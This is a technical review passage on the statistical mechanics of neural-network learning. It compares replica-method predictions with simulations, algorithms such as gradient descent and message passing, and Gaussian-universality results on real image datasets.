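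Larger networks would not have helped much with any realistic amount of computation. The fit for the perceptron gives ν = 1.68, so halving the remaining finite-size shift requires 3.2 times as many weights. Going from 30 weights to 96 would multiply the computation by 2⁶⁶.

Earlier studies had often measured the load at which half of the training sets are storable and extrapolated it linearly in 1/N. Nadler and Fink pointed out that the difference between this load and the capacity shrinks as N^(−1/ν), which is linear in 1/N only if ν = 1. They also criticised several simulations with ±1 inputs that had found 0.83 or 0.833, because most gave no error estimate for the extrapolated value and the choice of network sizes was somewhat arbitrary. Those values were correct, but they are weak evidence for the prediction because it was already known and the extrapolation left so much freedom.

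*The binary perceptron and general aspects of non-self-averaged quantities* (Kanter and Shvartser, 1993) went further and suggested, based on its simulations, that the capacity might differ from one training set to another even in an infinite network. The theorem rules this out too, since it gives the same capacity for almost every training set.

### A count that explains the parity machine

The enumeration agrees much better with theory for parity machines, and counting the different functions explains both the agreement and the last column of the table. Reversing all the weights of an even number of hidden units leaves the output unchanged, so each function has 2^(K−1) equivalent weight vectors, and there are 2^(N−K+1) different functions. Each one fits P random labels with probability 2^(−P), so at a load of 1 (P = N) the expected number that fit is 2^(1−K).

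If the functions succeed or fail independently, the number that fit has a Poisson distribution, and at least one fits with probability

1 − exp(−2^(1−K)).

For two to five hidden units this gives 39%, 22%, 12% and 6%, very close to the measured shares. The expected number depends on the load only through (α − 1)N, so the count also predicts ν = 1, and the fitted values lie between 0.91 and 1.02. The enumeration therefore supports both the value of the parity machine's capacity and the explanation that different weight settings give almost unrelated outputs.

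Based on the falling shares, Nadler and Fink judged two hidden units to be the best choice for a parity machine. Two units already give a capacity close to the limit, and adding more makes it less likely that a small network can store a training set near that load.

### The sizes of the cells

Capacity is a single number, so a wrong theory could predict it correctly by accident. Weigt and Engel (1996), in *Multifractality and percolation in the coupling space of perceptrons*, tested a whole distribution. P unlabeled inputs divide the weight vectors into cells, and all the vectors in a cell produce the same P outputs. Let a cell of size a contain a fraction 2^(−aN) of all weight vectors, and let 2^(Nf(a)) be the number of such cells. The replica method predicts f(a).

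This function describes both storage and learning. Random labels select a cell regardless of its size, so storage depends on the most common cells, at the peak of f. A random teacher is more likely to be in a large cell, so learning depends on the cells that together contain most of the weight vectors, where the slope of f is 1. In the binary perceptron, a cell with a = 1 contains one weight vector, or so few that the difference doesn't matter. The most common cells reach this size at a load of 0.833, which is the storage capacity. The teacher's cell reaches it at 1.245, where the error jumps to zero.

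Weigt and Engel enumerated all weight vectors for networks of 10 to 30 binary weights, averaging over 10,000 sets of Gaussian inputs for the smallest networks and 10 for the largest. They went through the weight vectors in Gray-code order, in which successive vectors differ in one weight, so each step requires only a small update of the weighted sums. They compared the cell sizes with theory for 6 and 12 inputs in networks of 30 weights, and for 20 inputs in networks of 24 weights.

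The measured histograms had the predicted shape but lay above the theoretical curves. This looks like an error in the theory until one counts the cells. At a low load nearly all 2^P cells exist, so their total number is fixed. In the limit, only the peak of the distribution matters, and its height is α. In a finite network the sizes spread over a range whose width shrinks as 1/√N, and the peak must be higher to keep the total the same:

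f_max ≈ α + (1/2N) log₂(N|f″| ln 2/2π),

where f″ is the curvature at the peak. At α = 0.5, the measured peaks followed this formula closely as N increased. Weigt and Engel took the curvature from the numerical data, so the test had some help, but the formula accounts for the sign of the discrepancy and for the way it shrinks.

### Monte Carlo learning curves

When a network has too many possible weight vectors to enumerate, physicists use Monte Carlo sampling. With binary weights, a typical program picks a weight at random and calculates ΔE, the number of training errors that flipping it would add. It flips the weight if ΔE is zero or negative, and otherwise flips it with probability e^(−ΔE/T). If the program runs for long enough, it visits weight vectors with the Boltzmann probabilities used in the theory.

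*Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* reports such simulations for two perceptrons with discrete weights, each learning from a teacher of its own type. When the output is the sign of the weighted sum, theory predicts a jump to perfect generalisation at every temperature. When the output is the weighted sum, theory predicts a jump from poor to good generalisation, but only at low temperatures, and the error then falls exponentially. The simulations agreed with these predictions quantitatively at high temperatures but only qualitatively at low ones.

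The predictions that disagreed with simulations at low temperatures came from the annealed and high-temperature approximations, so the disagreement is not evidence against the replica method. For the binary perceptron at zero temperature, the annealed approximation puts the jump at a load of 1.448 instead of 1.245, so even a perfect simulation would disagree with it.

Meir and Fontanari (1992), in *Learning from examples in weight-constrained neural networks*, used Monte Carlo simulations to verify replica results for perceptrons with discrete weights. They found three qualitatively different patterns in how the training and generalisation errors change with the number of examples, depending on the network and the source of the examples. They suggested that a user could judge from these patterns whether a network suits its task, since the training error is measurable.

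With continuous weights, a sampler has to move through a region of weight space that shrinks as examples are added. In *The cell spectrum of perceptrons with biased patterns*, Berg and Engel (1997) introduced a simple algorithm for Gibbs learning to compare their replica results for biased inputs and outputs with simulations.

### Slow equilibration near a jump

A Monte Carlo run is a fair test of a replica prediction only if it has reached equilibrium, which is hard near a jump in the learning curve. In the binary perceptron, a run that starts from random weights first enters the metastable state that Sompolinsky and colleagues described, which generalizes poorly, and must cross a barrier to leave it.

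The high-temperature free energy F(R) of the binary perceptron has a barrier between the good and poor states. At the load where the two states become equally deep, the barrier is 0.055 per weight, so the time to cross it grows roughly as e^(0.055N). At α/T = 1.9, well beyond the jump, the barrier is still 0.018 per weight.

| Number of weights | Slowdown at the jump, α/T = 1.69 | Slowdown at α/T = 1.9 |
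|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 5 | about 2 |
| 100 | about 250 | about 6 |
| 1,000 | about 10²⁴ | about 50 million |

Small and large networks therefore both give misleading curves. A network with 30 weights crosses the barrier in both directions many times during a run, so its average error falls smoothly, with no visible jump. A network with 1,000 weights may stay in the poor state for the whole run at α/T = 1.9, with an error of 26% where theory predicts zero. If this were mistaken for equilibrium, the jump would seem to occur at a much larger α/T than predicted.

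At low temperatures the landscape also has many local traps. *Variational studies and replica symmetry breaking in the generalization problem* (Botelho, Mattos and Caticha, 2000) cites Heinz Horner's finding that a binary perceptron needs a time exponential in N to learn. Simulated annealing, which lowers the temperature gradually, failed to reach the best solutions when the temperature fell linearly over a time polynomial in N. For unlearnable rules, the high barriers of the spin-glass phases described by Seung and colleagues should make the best solutions similarly hard to reach.

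Starting some runs from random weights and others from the teacher's weights can reveal runs that are stuck away from equilibrium. If both starting points give the same error, the result probably describes equilibrium. If the errors differ, at least one run is stuck, and the simulation alone may not show which state is stable.

Fully connected committee machines with many hidden units are an extreme case, because their symmetric state always remains metastable. A run from random weights should therefore stay on the plateau at loads far above 7.65, the predicted load for specialisation, and this would not be evidence for or against the prediction. A simulation that tests the specialised state has to start near the teacher.

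### Wide two-layer networks

Barbier and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tested the earlier version of their theory for hidden layers as wide as the input. Their networks had 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, which gives 11,250 hidden weights, and they fixed all the readouts at the teacher's value.

The simulations for binary hidden weights used Monte Carlo sampling with three polynomial activations and averaged the results over 16 training sets. The errors closely followed the predicted curves in both the universal and the specialised phase. But the runs started near the teacher, and below the predicted transition they stayed on the specialised curve for as long as that state was metastable. The runs therefore confirm the error of each state but not the load at which the specialised state takes over, which comes only from comparing the calculated free entropies.

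Runs with ReLU and the similar activation ELU were less conclusive. When the labels had little noise, even runs that started near the teacher got stuck before reaching equilibrium. With more noise, the predicted transition moved to loads too high for the program to sample.

For Gaussian hidden weights, Barbier and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as the position of a moving particle. The program gives the particle a random velocity, follows its motion under forces that push it towards a better fit, and accepts or rejects the new position. With ReLU and a noise variance of 0.1, the predicted transition is at P/d² = 5.54, or about 125,000 examples for this network. Runs from the two starting points, averaged over nine training sets, followed different branches of the theory, and only those that started near the teacher reached the specialised branch.

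They calculated the error of each run from a single sampled student and 10,000 test inputs. In Bayes-optimal learning, the mean squared difference between a random student and the teacher is twice the optimal error, so they halved the measured difference. This assumes that each run has reached equilibrium within the state it occupies. The halved value would be meaningless for a badly stuck run, so the match with the theoretical curves also supports this assumption.

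In some other cases, runs from random weights approached the specialised error, but the time this took seemed to grow exponentially with the input dimension. When the readouts varied continuously, the simulations did not establish whether the specialised state is hard to find.

The most informative of these experiments tests the theory's assumption that only matched pairs of student and teacher units contribute to the cubic and higher components of the output. If this is true, the overlap of the ℓ-th component must equal the ℓ-th power of the overlap between matched units. Barbier and colleagues tracked these overlaps in networks with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, during runs that started from the teacher's weights. At P/d² = 5, the relation held throughout the run, even before equilibrium. At P/d² = 0.5, the students lost all resemblance to the teacher's individual units, while the overlap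 of the quadratic component settled at the value predicted for the universal phase. Since the same start led away from the specialised state at the lower load, that state cannot be an artefact of the starting point at the higher load.

Nguyen and Barbier used networks of the same size to test their predictions for features of unequal strength. They compared the overlap of every feature and the total error with theory, using the activation tanh(2h), a noise variance of 0.04 and feature strengths proportional to i^(−0.3). The averages over nine runs agreed with the predictions at each number of examples they tried, and simulations with two hidden layers agreed as well. Since the runs started with the features predicted to be learnable already in place, testing how many features are learnable would require runs that find them without starting from them, or a separate calculation of the free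 energy from the samples.

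## Networks trained by practical algorithms

The Gardner volume gives every solution equal weight, but a training algorithm stops at the first solution it reaches, which may belong to a tiny and unusual minority. An algorithm can also fail to find a solution at loads where solutions exist, or leave a student with a higher error than is achievable with the same data.

### Gradient descent below capacity

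When the margin is zero or positive, a perceptron's solutions form a convex set, and simple algorithms can find one right up to capacity. Annesi and colleagues therefore tested gradient descent on two non-convex problems whose capacity they had calculated with full RSB, the perceptron with a negative margin and the ReLU tree committee. The number of errors has no useful gradient, because a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged. They minimised a smooth substitute instead, in which each example costs

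ln(1 + e^(−γx))/γ,

where x is the amount by which the example's stability exceeds the required margin and γ is a constant.

The perceptrons trained at a margin of −0.5 had 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 weights, and those trained at −1.5 had 100 to 300. The committees had 100 hidden units and up to 4,000 weights. A run counted as a failure if it found no solution within 2 million passes through the data for a perceptron, or 100,000 for a committee.

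As the networks grew, the change from success to failure became sharper, as one would expect near a true threshold, but it happened clearly below capacity in all three cases. Longer runs might succeed at somewhat higher loads, and Annesi and colleagues left open whether better algorithms could reach capacity. For some negative margins, incremental approximate message passing provably can, because the overlaps of typical solutions have no gap there. Gradient descent fell short whether or not the overlaps had a gap, so its failure does not always mean that the problem is hard.

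The smooth cost also makes gradient descent more likely to find solutions that are rarer than typical ones but tolerate larger changes to the inputs and weights. Annesi and colleagues suggest that gradient descent moves towards these atypical solutions and fails once it can no longer reach them. Nobody can yet predict where this happens for continuous weights. In this case, the calculation that works for binary weights gives a threshold that simple algorithms easily exceed.

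### A proof that typical binary solutions are isolated

Typical solutions differ most clearly from those that algorithms find when the weights are binary. Gong and Li (2026) proved in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* that typical solutions are isolated at every positive load and every margin. With probability close to 1, all but a fraction e^(−c√N) of the solutions have no other solution within δN weight flips, where c and δ are positive constants.

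Earlier proofs covered only models such as the symmetric binary perceptron, where the number of solutions Z is usually close to its average. This does not hold for the ordinary binary perceptron, so Gong and Li looked for an argument unaffected by fluctuations in Z.

The proof uses a Poisson-distributed number of examples. Each example permits a set of weight vectors, and the numbers of examples permitting different sets are then independent. If w is a solution, adding another example that w fits can only remove other solutions, which makes a nearby vector w′ less likely to be a solution but increases 1/Z. These two quantities are therefore negatively correlated, so the average of their product is at most the product of their averages. Summing over all w then removes Z from the bound.

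What remains is the rough count of weight flips that had already suggested isolation.

### How far algorithms get with binary weights

Algorithms nevertheless find solutions with binary weights. In 1998 Kim and Roche proved that a method based on repeated majority votes finds them at zero margin for loads below 0.005. Shuangping Li, Tselil Schramm and Kangjie Zhou later proved that another efficient algorithm works for loads up to 0.1.

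*The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron* (Jo and Lee, 2026) more than tripled this value with an online algorithm, which sets the weights one at a time. When it sets weight k, it can use the first k inputs of every example but none of the later ones, and it cannot change the weight afterwards.

Each choice of sign adds one small Gaussian number to every example's running weighted sum. By choosing the sign, the algorithm can push all these sums in a preferred direction, but the average push per step is at most √(2/(πN)), the mean absolute value of a Gaussian number with variance 1/N. It has to share this push among αN examples. In a large network, each sum behaves like a Brownian motion with an adjustable drift, and it must end above the margin. The mean squared drift can be at most 2/(πα) at any time. If E is the smallest limit on the mean squared drift that still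 allows every sum to end above the margin, the highest load an online algorithm can reach is

α_online = 2/(πE).

At zero margin, a computer-assisted proof shows that E lies between 1.736 and 1.944, so the online threshold is between 0.327 and 0.367. For large positive margins, the online threshold and the capacity both approach 2/(πκ²), so requiring the algorithm to be online reduces the achievable load very little. For very negative margins, the capacity is larger than the online threshold by a factor of order κ².

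Practical algorithms without a proof reach much higher loads. *Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron* (Stojnic, 2026) puts the limit of the best ones at a load between 0.75 and 0.77.

| Load α | Binary perceptron at zero margin |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | Kim and Roche's algorithm provably works below this load |
| 0.1 | Li, Schramm and Zhou's algorithm provably works up to this load |
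| 0.327 | Jo and Lee's online algorithm provably works below this load |
| 0.367 | No online algorithm works reliably above this load |
| 0.75–0.77 | The best practical algorithms stop finding solutions |
| 0.833 | Storage capacity |

### Dense clusters

In 2015 Carlo Baldassi, Riccardo Zecchina and co-workers proposed an explanation for the success of practical algorithms. Besides the isolated solutions, there are rare regions where exponentially many solutions lie close together. These regions contain an exponentially small share of all solutions, so the ordinary replica calculation misses them. Baldassi and co-workers found them by favoring weight vectors with high local entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of solutions within a given distance.

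Emmanuel Abbe, Shuangping Li and Allan Sly proved part of this picture at small loads. They showed that a cluster of solutions connected by single weight flips extends across almost the whole hypercube, and that a majority-vote algorithm finds solutions in it. By Gong and Li's theorem, any such cluster contains at most a fraction e^(−c√N) of the solutions.

In *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) call an algorithm stable if a slight random change in the training inputs changes only a small fraction of its output. They show that if a stable algorithm finds a solution with probability approaching 1, the probability that this solution is isolated approaches zero.

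If a stable algorithm reliably found isolated solutions, its output would hardly move after a slight change in the inputs and would again be an isolated solution. There would then almost always be exactly one solution near the old one. Gong and colleagues proved that this is impossible, because the number of nearby solutions after such a change remains uncertain.

Kim and Roche's algorithm is provably stable, and Gong and colleagues expect Li, Schramm and Zhou's to be stable too. Krauth and Mézard's entropy correctly counts the typical solutions, but these algorithms almost never return one of them.

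### The overlap gap

If algorithms depend on dense clusters, they should fail where these clusters break up. One way to locate that point is to look for the overlap gap property, which holds when no two solutions have an overlap in some intermediate range.

Such a gap can make stable algorithms fail. To show this, one replaces the training set with an independent one in many small steps and runs the algorithm after each step. A stable algorithm's output changes only slightly each time, so its overlap with the first output falls gradually from 1 to a low value. If the gap also applies to solutions of different training sets along the way, the algorithm must fail at some step, because the overlap cannot jump across the forbidden range.

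In the ordinary binary perceptron, the gap is conjectured to begin at a load of about 0.77, close to where the best practical algorithms stop finding solutions. The symmetric model allows more precise calculations. If every stability must lie between −1 and 1, a weight vector fits a random example with probability 0.683, so the expected number of solutions is 2^N × 0.683^(αN). This falls below one at α = 1.816, the model's proven capacity.

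Earlier work showed that an overlap gap exists above a load of 1.71 for pairs of solutions and 1.667 for triples. Stojnic (2026), in *Ultrametric OGP*, considered larger groups whose overlaps follow the pattern of a family tree. Above a load of 1.658, groups with certain one-level patterns do not exist, and with two levels the bound falls to 1.622. The local-entropy calculation predicts that the dense clusters break up at about 1.58, and Stojnic's parametric calculation appears to converge to between 1.59 and 1.60. For the ordinary binary perceptron, the parametric calculation gives 0.775 to 0.776.

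The agreement suggests, but does not prove, that efficient algorithms stop finding solutions well below capacity in the symmetric model. Stojnic's parametric estimates drop an ordering condition on the parameters, and doing so has no physical interpretation so far. An overlap gap also doesn't always make a problem hard. Stojnic notes that a shortest-path problem has one even though efficient algorithms can solve it.

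### Approximate message passing

Approximate message passing, which Ding and Sun used in their proof, is also a practical learning algorithm. When a teacher provides the labels, the algorithm can iteratively estimate the average of each weight over all teachers consistent with the data.

For a large binary perceptron, two numbers describe the algorithm's progress. One is the overlap q between the estimated weights and the teacher, and the other is the strength r of the evidence about each weight. Each round calculates

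r = [α/(π√(1−q))] ∫Dt e^(−qt²/2)/H(√q t),

and then replaces q by ∫Dz tanh(r + √r z).

The values at which q stops changing are the stationary points of the replica formula. The equilibrium prediction is the highest maximum, whereas the algorithm starts at q = 0 and stops at the first stationary point it reaches. At a load of 1.4, for instance, the examples already determine the teacher, but the algorithm does not find it. The first round raises q to 0.51, and later rounds raise it to about 0.79, where it stays and the estimated weights misclassify about 15% of new inputs. Above a load of 1.49, this stopping point disappears and the algorithm finds the teacher.

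Other networks with binary weights have similar gaps. The loads below are the numbers of examples per input.

| Network | Examples determine the teacher | Message passing finds it | Additional data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, two classes | 1.25 | 1.49 | 20% |
| Perceptron, three classes | 2.45 | 2.89 | 18% |
| Fully connected committee, two hidden units | 1.54 | 1.99 | 29% |

In a fully connected committee with many hidden units and continuous weights, message passing that starts in the metastable symmetric state never leaves it, so the gap extends to arbitrarily large loads. These gaps apply to message passing, and another efficient algorithm might succeed at the same loads.

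### Small networks trained to convergence

In the 1990s, Müller, Finke and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces the predicted learning curves (*Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*). They trained two-layer networks with up to 256 weights and biases on up to 32,768 examples. The networks had sigmoid hidden units and output a probability for each class. The labels were noisy because they were drawn from the class probabilities of a random teacher network with the same architecture. They trained the student networks by conjugate gradient descent, tested them on 100,000 new examples and averaged the results over 128 to 512 training sets.

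Their main prediction came from Shun-ichi Amari's statistical theory and not from the replica method. For a student with m parameters and t examples, the average negative log-likelihood of a new label should approach

H₀ + m/(2t),

where H₀ is the value for the teacher itself. In a network with eight inputs, eight hidden units and four classes, m is 108, which gives a slope of 54 when the error is plotted against 1/t. Above about 3,000 examples, the measured slope was 57. For three networks with 16 inputs, the measured slopes were between 2% below and 14% above m/2.

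The replica calculations for committee machines are relevant to the results with fewer examples. Up to about 400 examples, the slope in the 108-parameter network was only 24, as if fewer than half of the parameters were in use. The error then fell faster than 1/t before following the predicted law. Müller and colleagues attributed the change to specialisation. They matched each student hidden unit with a teacher unit and found that the overlap rose from 0.35 at 100 examples to 0.9 at 8,000.

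The rise was gradual, so the experiment supports specialisation but not a sharp transition, which would be hard to see with only eight hidden units. With few examples, the students' initial weights made no difference, even when they matched the teacher's. With many examples, students that began at random weights ended with a somewhat higher error than those that began at the teacher's weights, but their error fell at almost the same rate.

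### Wide networks and ADAM

Theory predicts that when the hidden layer is as wide as the input, a student with enough data can do much better by specialising. Barbier and colleagues tested a message-passing algorithm that estimates the matrix S in the quadratic component of the output but never the individual hidden units, so it cannot specialise. Its error followed the predicted universal curve at every amount of data they tested, even where Monte Carlo sampling got stuck at a higher error. It is not known whether any efficient algorithm can do better with a number of examples proportional to d².

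Barbier and colleagues also used ADAM, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. They reported that the error fell quickly at first, remained on a long plateau and then slowly approached the value for a specialised student. In some cases, the training time seemed to grow exponentially with the input dimension d. With Gaussian readouts, the experiments did not show whether specialisation is hard.

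Nguyen and Barbier compared networks trained with ADAM against their scaling laws for features of unequal strength. The teacher had 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, with the strength of the i-th unit proportional to 1/i. The students had between 10 and 100 hidden units and also learned their readouts. At two examples per teacher weight, or 40,000 in all, a narrower student had a lower test error than one as wide as the teacher. The error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the student's width up to a critical width and then rose, because wider students fitted noise in place of features they could not learn.

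When the student's width was close to the predicted number of learnable features, its error followed both predicted power laws, first P^(−1/2) and then 1/P. Nguyen and Barbier suggest that ADAM needs a higher signal-to-noise ratio to learn each feature than the best possible student does, which would change the constants but not the exponents. With the largest training sets, the student did not learn about 5% of the features, all among the weakest, and its error fell more slowly than 1/P. The experiments could not show whether this was a limit of efficient algorithms or a result of the training settings.

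## Structured inputs and real data

Most simulations that test replica predictions use the same artificial data as the theory, with independent input components and labels that are random or come from a teacher network. In a photograph, by contrast, the pixels are strongly correlated, and nobody knows a simple formula for whether it contains a cat. Whether the predictions apply to such data depends on where the calculation uses each assumption about the inputs and labels.

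### Where each assumption enters

Gardner's calculation assumes that the input components are independent. In the average over one random example, this makes the covariance of two replicas' stabilities equal to the overlap w_a·w_b/N. If the inputs have a covariance matrix Σ, the covariance of the stabilities becomes w_aᵀΣw_b/N. The energy term keeps its form, but the entropy term must now count the weight vectors with a given value of w_aᵀΣw_b/N, so it depends on the eigenvalues of Σ.

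Random labels disappear from the calculation because reversing the signs of all the stabilities leaves their Gaussian distribution unchanged. Labels correlated with the inputs generally remain, as in Gardner's biased patterns. A teacher perceptron adds only the overlap R to the calculation, but an arbitrary rule may not be describable with so few quantities.

When the student knows the teacher's architecture, R = q and replica symmetry breaking is ruled out. *Spatially heterogeneous learning by a deep student machine* (2023) notes that this guarantee is lost when structured data give teacher and student different architectures. A convex training loss can also rule out replica symmetry breaking, which is why most results on structured data are for linear students trained on convex losses.

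### Only the projected input has to be Gaussian

Urbanczik points out that Gardner's calculation requires w·x to be Gaussian, not x itself. If the components of x are independent, w·x is Gaussian for most weight vectors by the central limit theorem. He also shows, using an argument he credits to Manfred Opper, that the components need not even be independent.

Suppose the components of w are independent standard Gaussians. For a fixed input x, w·x/√N is then Gaussian with variance |x|²/N. If this variance is close to 1 for nearly every input, the distribution of w·x/√N over inputs, averaged over w, is close to a standard Gaussian. A single typical w gives nearly the same distribution if two independent inputs are usually almost orthogonal, because their projections are then almost independent and the distribution hardly varies from one w to another. Inputs with correlated components can satisfy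 both conditions.

The argument covers typical weight vectors, but the version space is a vanishingly small part of the sphere. Urbanczik did not expect this to cause problems, though he thought this expectation would be difficult to prove. It could matter because training selects directions in which the two classes differ, and the data may be least Gaussian in those directions.

The argument also fails if the length of x varies, as it does for photographs that differ in brightness. This variation does not affect a perceptron without a threshold or margin, because multiplying an input by a positive number does not change the sign of w·x, but it matters for losses that depend on the size of w·x. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2024) reviews earlier work in which the errors of regression and classification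 depend on the distribution of a random scale factor.

### The hidden manifold model

In *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2019) objected that theories that assume independent inputs leave out even the covariances of real data. Images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. By earlier estimates, they vary along about 14 dimensions in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and about 35 in CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values each.

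Their hidden manifold model builds inputs with this property. It draws D independent Gaussian coordinates c, mixes them with a fixed matrix F into N numbers u_i, and applies a nonlinear function f to each:

x_i = f(u_i), with u = Fc/√D.

A teacher network computes the input's label from the coordinates c, which the student does not receive. D and N both go to infinity with their ratio fixed.

The model is solvable because the fields of the student's and teacher's hidden units are jointly Gaussian, even though the inputs are not. Goldt and colleagues call this the Gaussian equivalence property. Only three averages of f matter, namely a = ⟨f(u)⟩, b = ⟨u f(u)⟩ and c₂ = ⟨f(u)²⟩, where u is a standard Gaussian. As far as the fields are concerned, each input behaves like

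a + b u_i + independent noise of variance c₂ − a² − b².

If f is the sign function, the informative part is 64% of the variance, as it is for the sign units of a committee machine. The student can average out much of the noise when N is much larger than D. If F is random and the label is the sign of a weighted sum of the hidden coordinates, then under the equivalence a linear student's lowest possible error is 3.2% at D/N = 14/784 and 7.8% at D/N = 0.1.

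The property requires a balance condition, under which the student's weights must not align too strongly with any column of F or with products of its columns. *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (2020) later gave rigorous conditions for single-layer generators and reported supporting experiments with deep, pre-trained generators.

Goldt and colleagues used the property to track how two-layer networks learn when gradient descent uses each example only once. With 10,000 inputs and 100 hidden coordinates, a single training run closely matched the calculated curves. Networks of different sizes first reached the error of a network with one hidden unit, and the larger ones then improved as their hidden units specialised. They found the same sequence on MNIST, CIFAR10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. These results support the qualitative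 picture of a plateau followed by specialisation, but they did not predict how many real images a network needs to leave the plateau.

*Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) gives the corresponding replica calculation for a student that trains on a fixed set of examples. The student is linear in x. Its field has one part that depends on the hidden coordinates and another that acts as noise, so the calculation needs the size of each part and the overlap with the teacher. The classification error is again an arccosine divided by π.

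In simulations with only 200 hidden coordinates, the training loss and error of logistic regression closely matched the formula. The formula also predicts that, without a weight penalty, the error of logistic regression peaks at the threshold where the data become linearly separable, whereas the error of least squares peaks where the number of weights equals the number of examples. Gerace and colleagues conjectured that the formula is exact for convex losses and warned that other losses might require replica symmetry breaking.

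### Learning curves from measured covariances

Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, replaced the hidden manifold with a Gaussian covariate model. The teacher uses one set of features, u, and the student another, v. The two sets are jointly Gaussian, with arbitrary covariances within and between them. They derived the learning curve with the replica method and proved it for convex losses with the kind of Gaussian comparison that Stojnic used for the perceptron's capacity.

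To apply the formula to a real dataset, they first passed all n_tot images through a fixed feature map, such as a layer of a trained network, and subtracted the means. For a linear teacher that reproduces the labels y exactly, the formula then needs only three averages over the dataset:

Ω = (1/n_tot) Σ v vᵀ, ρ = (1/n_tot) Σ y², and φ = (1/n_tot) Σ y v.

Ω describes how the student's features vary together, ρ is the mean squared label, and φ is the correlation of each feature with the label. Nobody has to construct the teacher, because every linear teacher that reproduces the labels gives the same three averages. Solving a small set of equations with these averages gives the student's mean squared prediction q and the average product m of its prediction and the label. For ridge regression, the mean squared error on new images is

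ρ + q − 2m.

Loureiro and colleagues compared such curves with students trained on random subsets of the images:

| Data and task | Training and measure of error | Theory and experiment |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even digit | Ridge regression, squared error | Agree for raw pixels and three other feature maps |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing worn above or below the waist | Ridge regression, squared error | Agree for a network's features at several stages of its training |
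| The same Fashion-MNIST task | Ridge regression, share of wrong labels | Clear mismatch |
| Artificial images from a generator trained on CIFAR10, labelled by a network | Logistic regression, training loss and share of wrong labels | Agree |
| Real CIFAR10 images in grey scale, animal or not | Logistic regression, training loss and share of wrong labels | Disagree |

Even for ridge regression, the model's learning curve separated from the one measured on real images when the training subset approached the full 70,000 images. In the model, a student with enough data recovers the teacher and makes no errors, whereas the error on real images levels off above zero.

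The theory works well for ridge regression because the squared error depends on the data only through covariances, and random matrix theory shows that these averages behave alike for many distributions. The share of wrong labels, however, depends on the whole distribution of w·v. This distribution fitted the theory well on generated images but differed from it on real CIFAR10 images, especially in the tails, so success on generated images is weak evidence that the theory holds for real ones.

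The agreement for ridge regression is also weak evidence that a teacher is a good model of how images get their labels. The calculation takes the correlations between labels and features from the full dataset, so the comparison tests whether the formula turns these averages into the right curve. The calculation does not predict the curve from a small training set alone.

### Random labels on real images

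The storage problem depends less on the structure of the data. Schläfli's count gives a capacity of 2 for inputs in general position, whatever their distribution. Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2022) asked in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels* whether the training loss also stays the same when the inputs are real images.

Gerace and colleagues modelled structured inputs as a mixture of Gaussian clouds with different centres. When the labels are random, knowing which cloud an input came from does not help to predict its label. They proved that the centres then have no effect on the minimum training loss for the usual convex losses. If all the clouds have the same covariance, the mixture has the same minimum training loss as a single Gaussian cloud with that covariance.

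Without a weight penalty or a required margin, the covariance Σ has no effect. Writing x = Σ^(1/2)z turns w·x into w′·z, with w′ = Σ^(1/2)w, so the perceptron is equivalent to one with independent inputs z and a different but unrestricted weight vector. The covariance matters when there is a penalty or margin because both depend on the length of w itself.

For the squared loss, the result holds for any mixture. With α examples per input dimension, the minimum loss is

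½(1 − 1/α) for α above 1,

and zero below. At α = 2, for instance, least squares fits half of the variance of the random labels by chance.

Gerace and colleagues tested these results on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and grey-scale CIFAR10 images after passing them through fixed feature maps, partly because some pixels never change and raw images may therefore not fill all the dimensions. With random labels, the training losses for squared loss and hinge loss were indistinguishable from the Gaussian predictions. A mixture of two clouds chosen to have very different covariances deviated only slightly. The theorem's requirement of equal covariances therefore seems to matter little for these datasets.

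The proof covers only convex losses. Gerace and colleagues conjecture that the same universality holds for the number of misclassified examples, which Gardner and Derrida minimised above capacity. The result concerns only the training loss.

### How informative directions break the equivalence

When the labels follow a rule, a good student aligns its weights with the informative directions. Mai and Liao studied classes whose inputs are sums of many independent factors, a few of which have a different mean in each class. The noise from the uninformative factors sums to a Gaussian in w·x, but the noise from the few informative ones keeps its original shape because the classifier gives each of them a large weight.

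Suppose a single informative factor equals 1.2y plus noise, where y = ±1 is the class and the noise has variance 1. If the noise is Gaussian, a classifier that uses this factor alone misclassifies 11.5% of inputs. If the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the same classifier makes no errors, although the factor has the same mean and variance within each class as before.

Mai and Liao showed that the Gaussian prediction for a classifier's error is correct if the informative factors are Gaussian within each class. With the squared loss, classifiers trained on the real data and on the matching Gaussian data perform equally well on any given test set. The squared loss is the best choice for Gaussian classes, but not in general.

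*When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) finds that Gaussian equivalence can fail even when the inputs are Gaussian. The student is linear in p random nonlinear features of a d-dimensional input, and both p and the number of examples grow as d². With this much data, the student can learn the quadratic part of a rule. If the rule depends only on the projection t = w*·x, the learned function contains a multiple of (t² − 1)/√2. This quantity has mean 0 and variance 1 but is positive on only 32% of inputs, while a Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance is positive half the time.

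In simulations with 50 inputs, the Gaussian prediction was correct only when both the training loss and the test loss were quadratic. For a random polynomial rule, which spreads over many directions, it was correct for every combination of losses tested. Wen and colleagues added a small number of non-Gaussian features to the Gaussian model and proved that the extended model gives the correct errors for a large class of rules and losses.

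Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, put these failures in a common form. The student's output on a new input is approximately

x·μ + Gaussian noise,

where μ is the average of the learned weights over training sets. The output is therefore Gaussian only if x·μ is. Their derivation rests partly on an unproved extension of the Gaussian comparison theorem.

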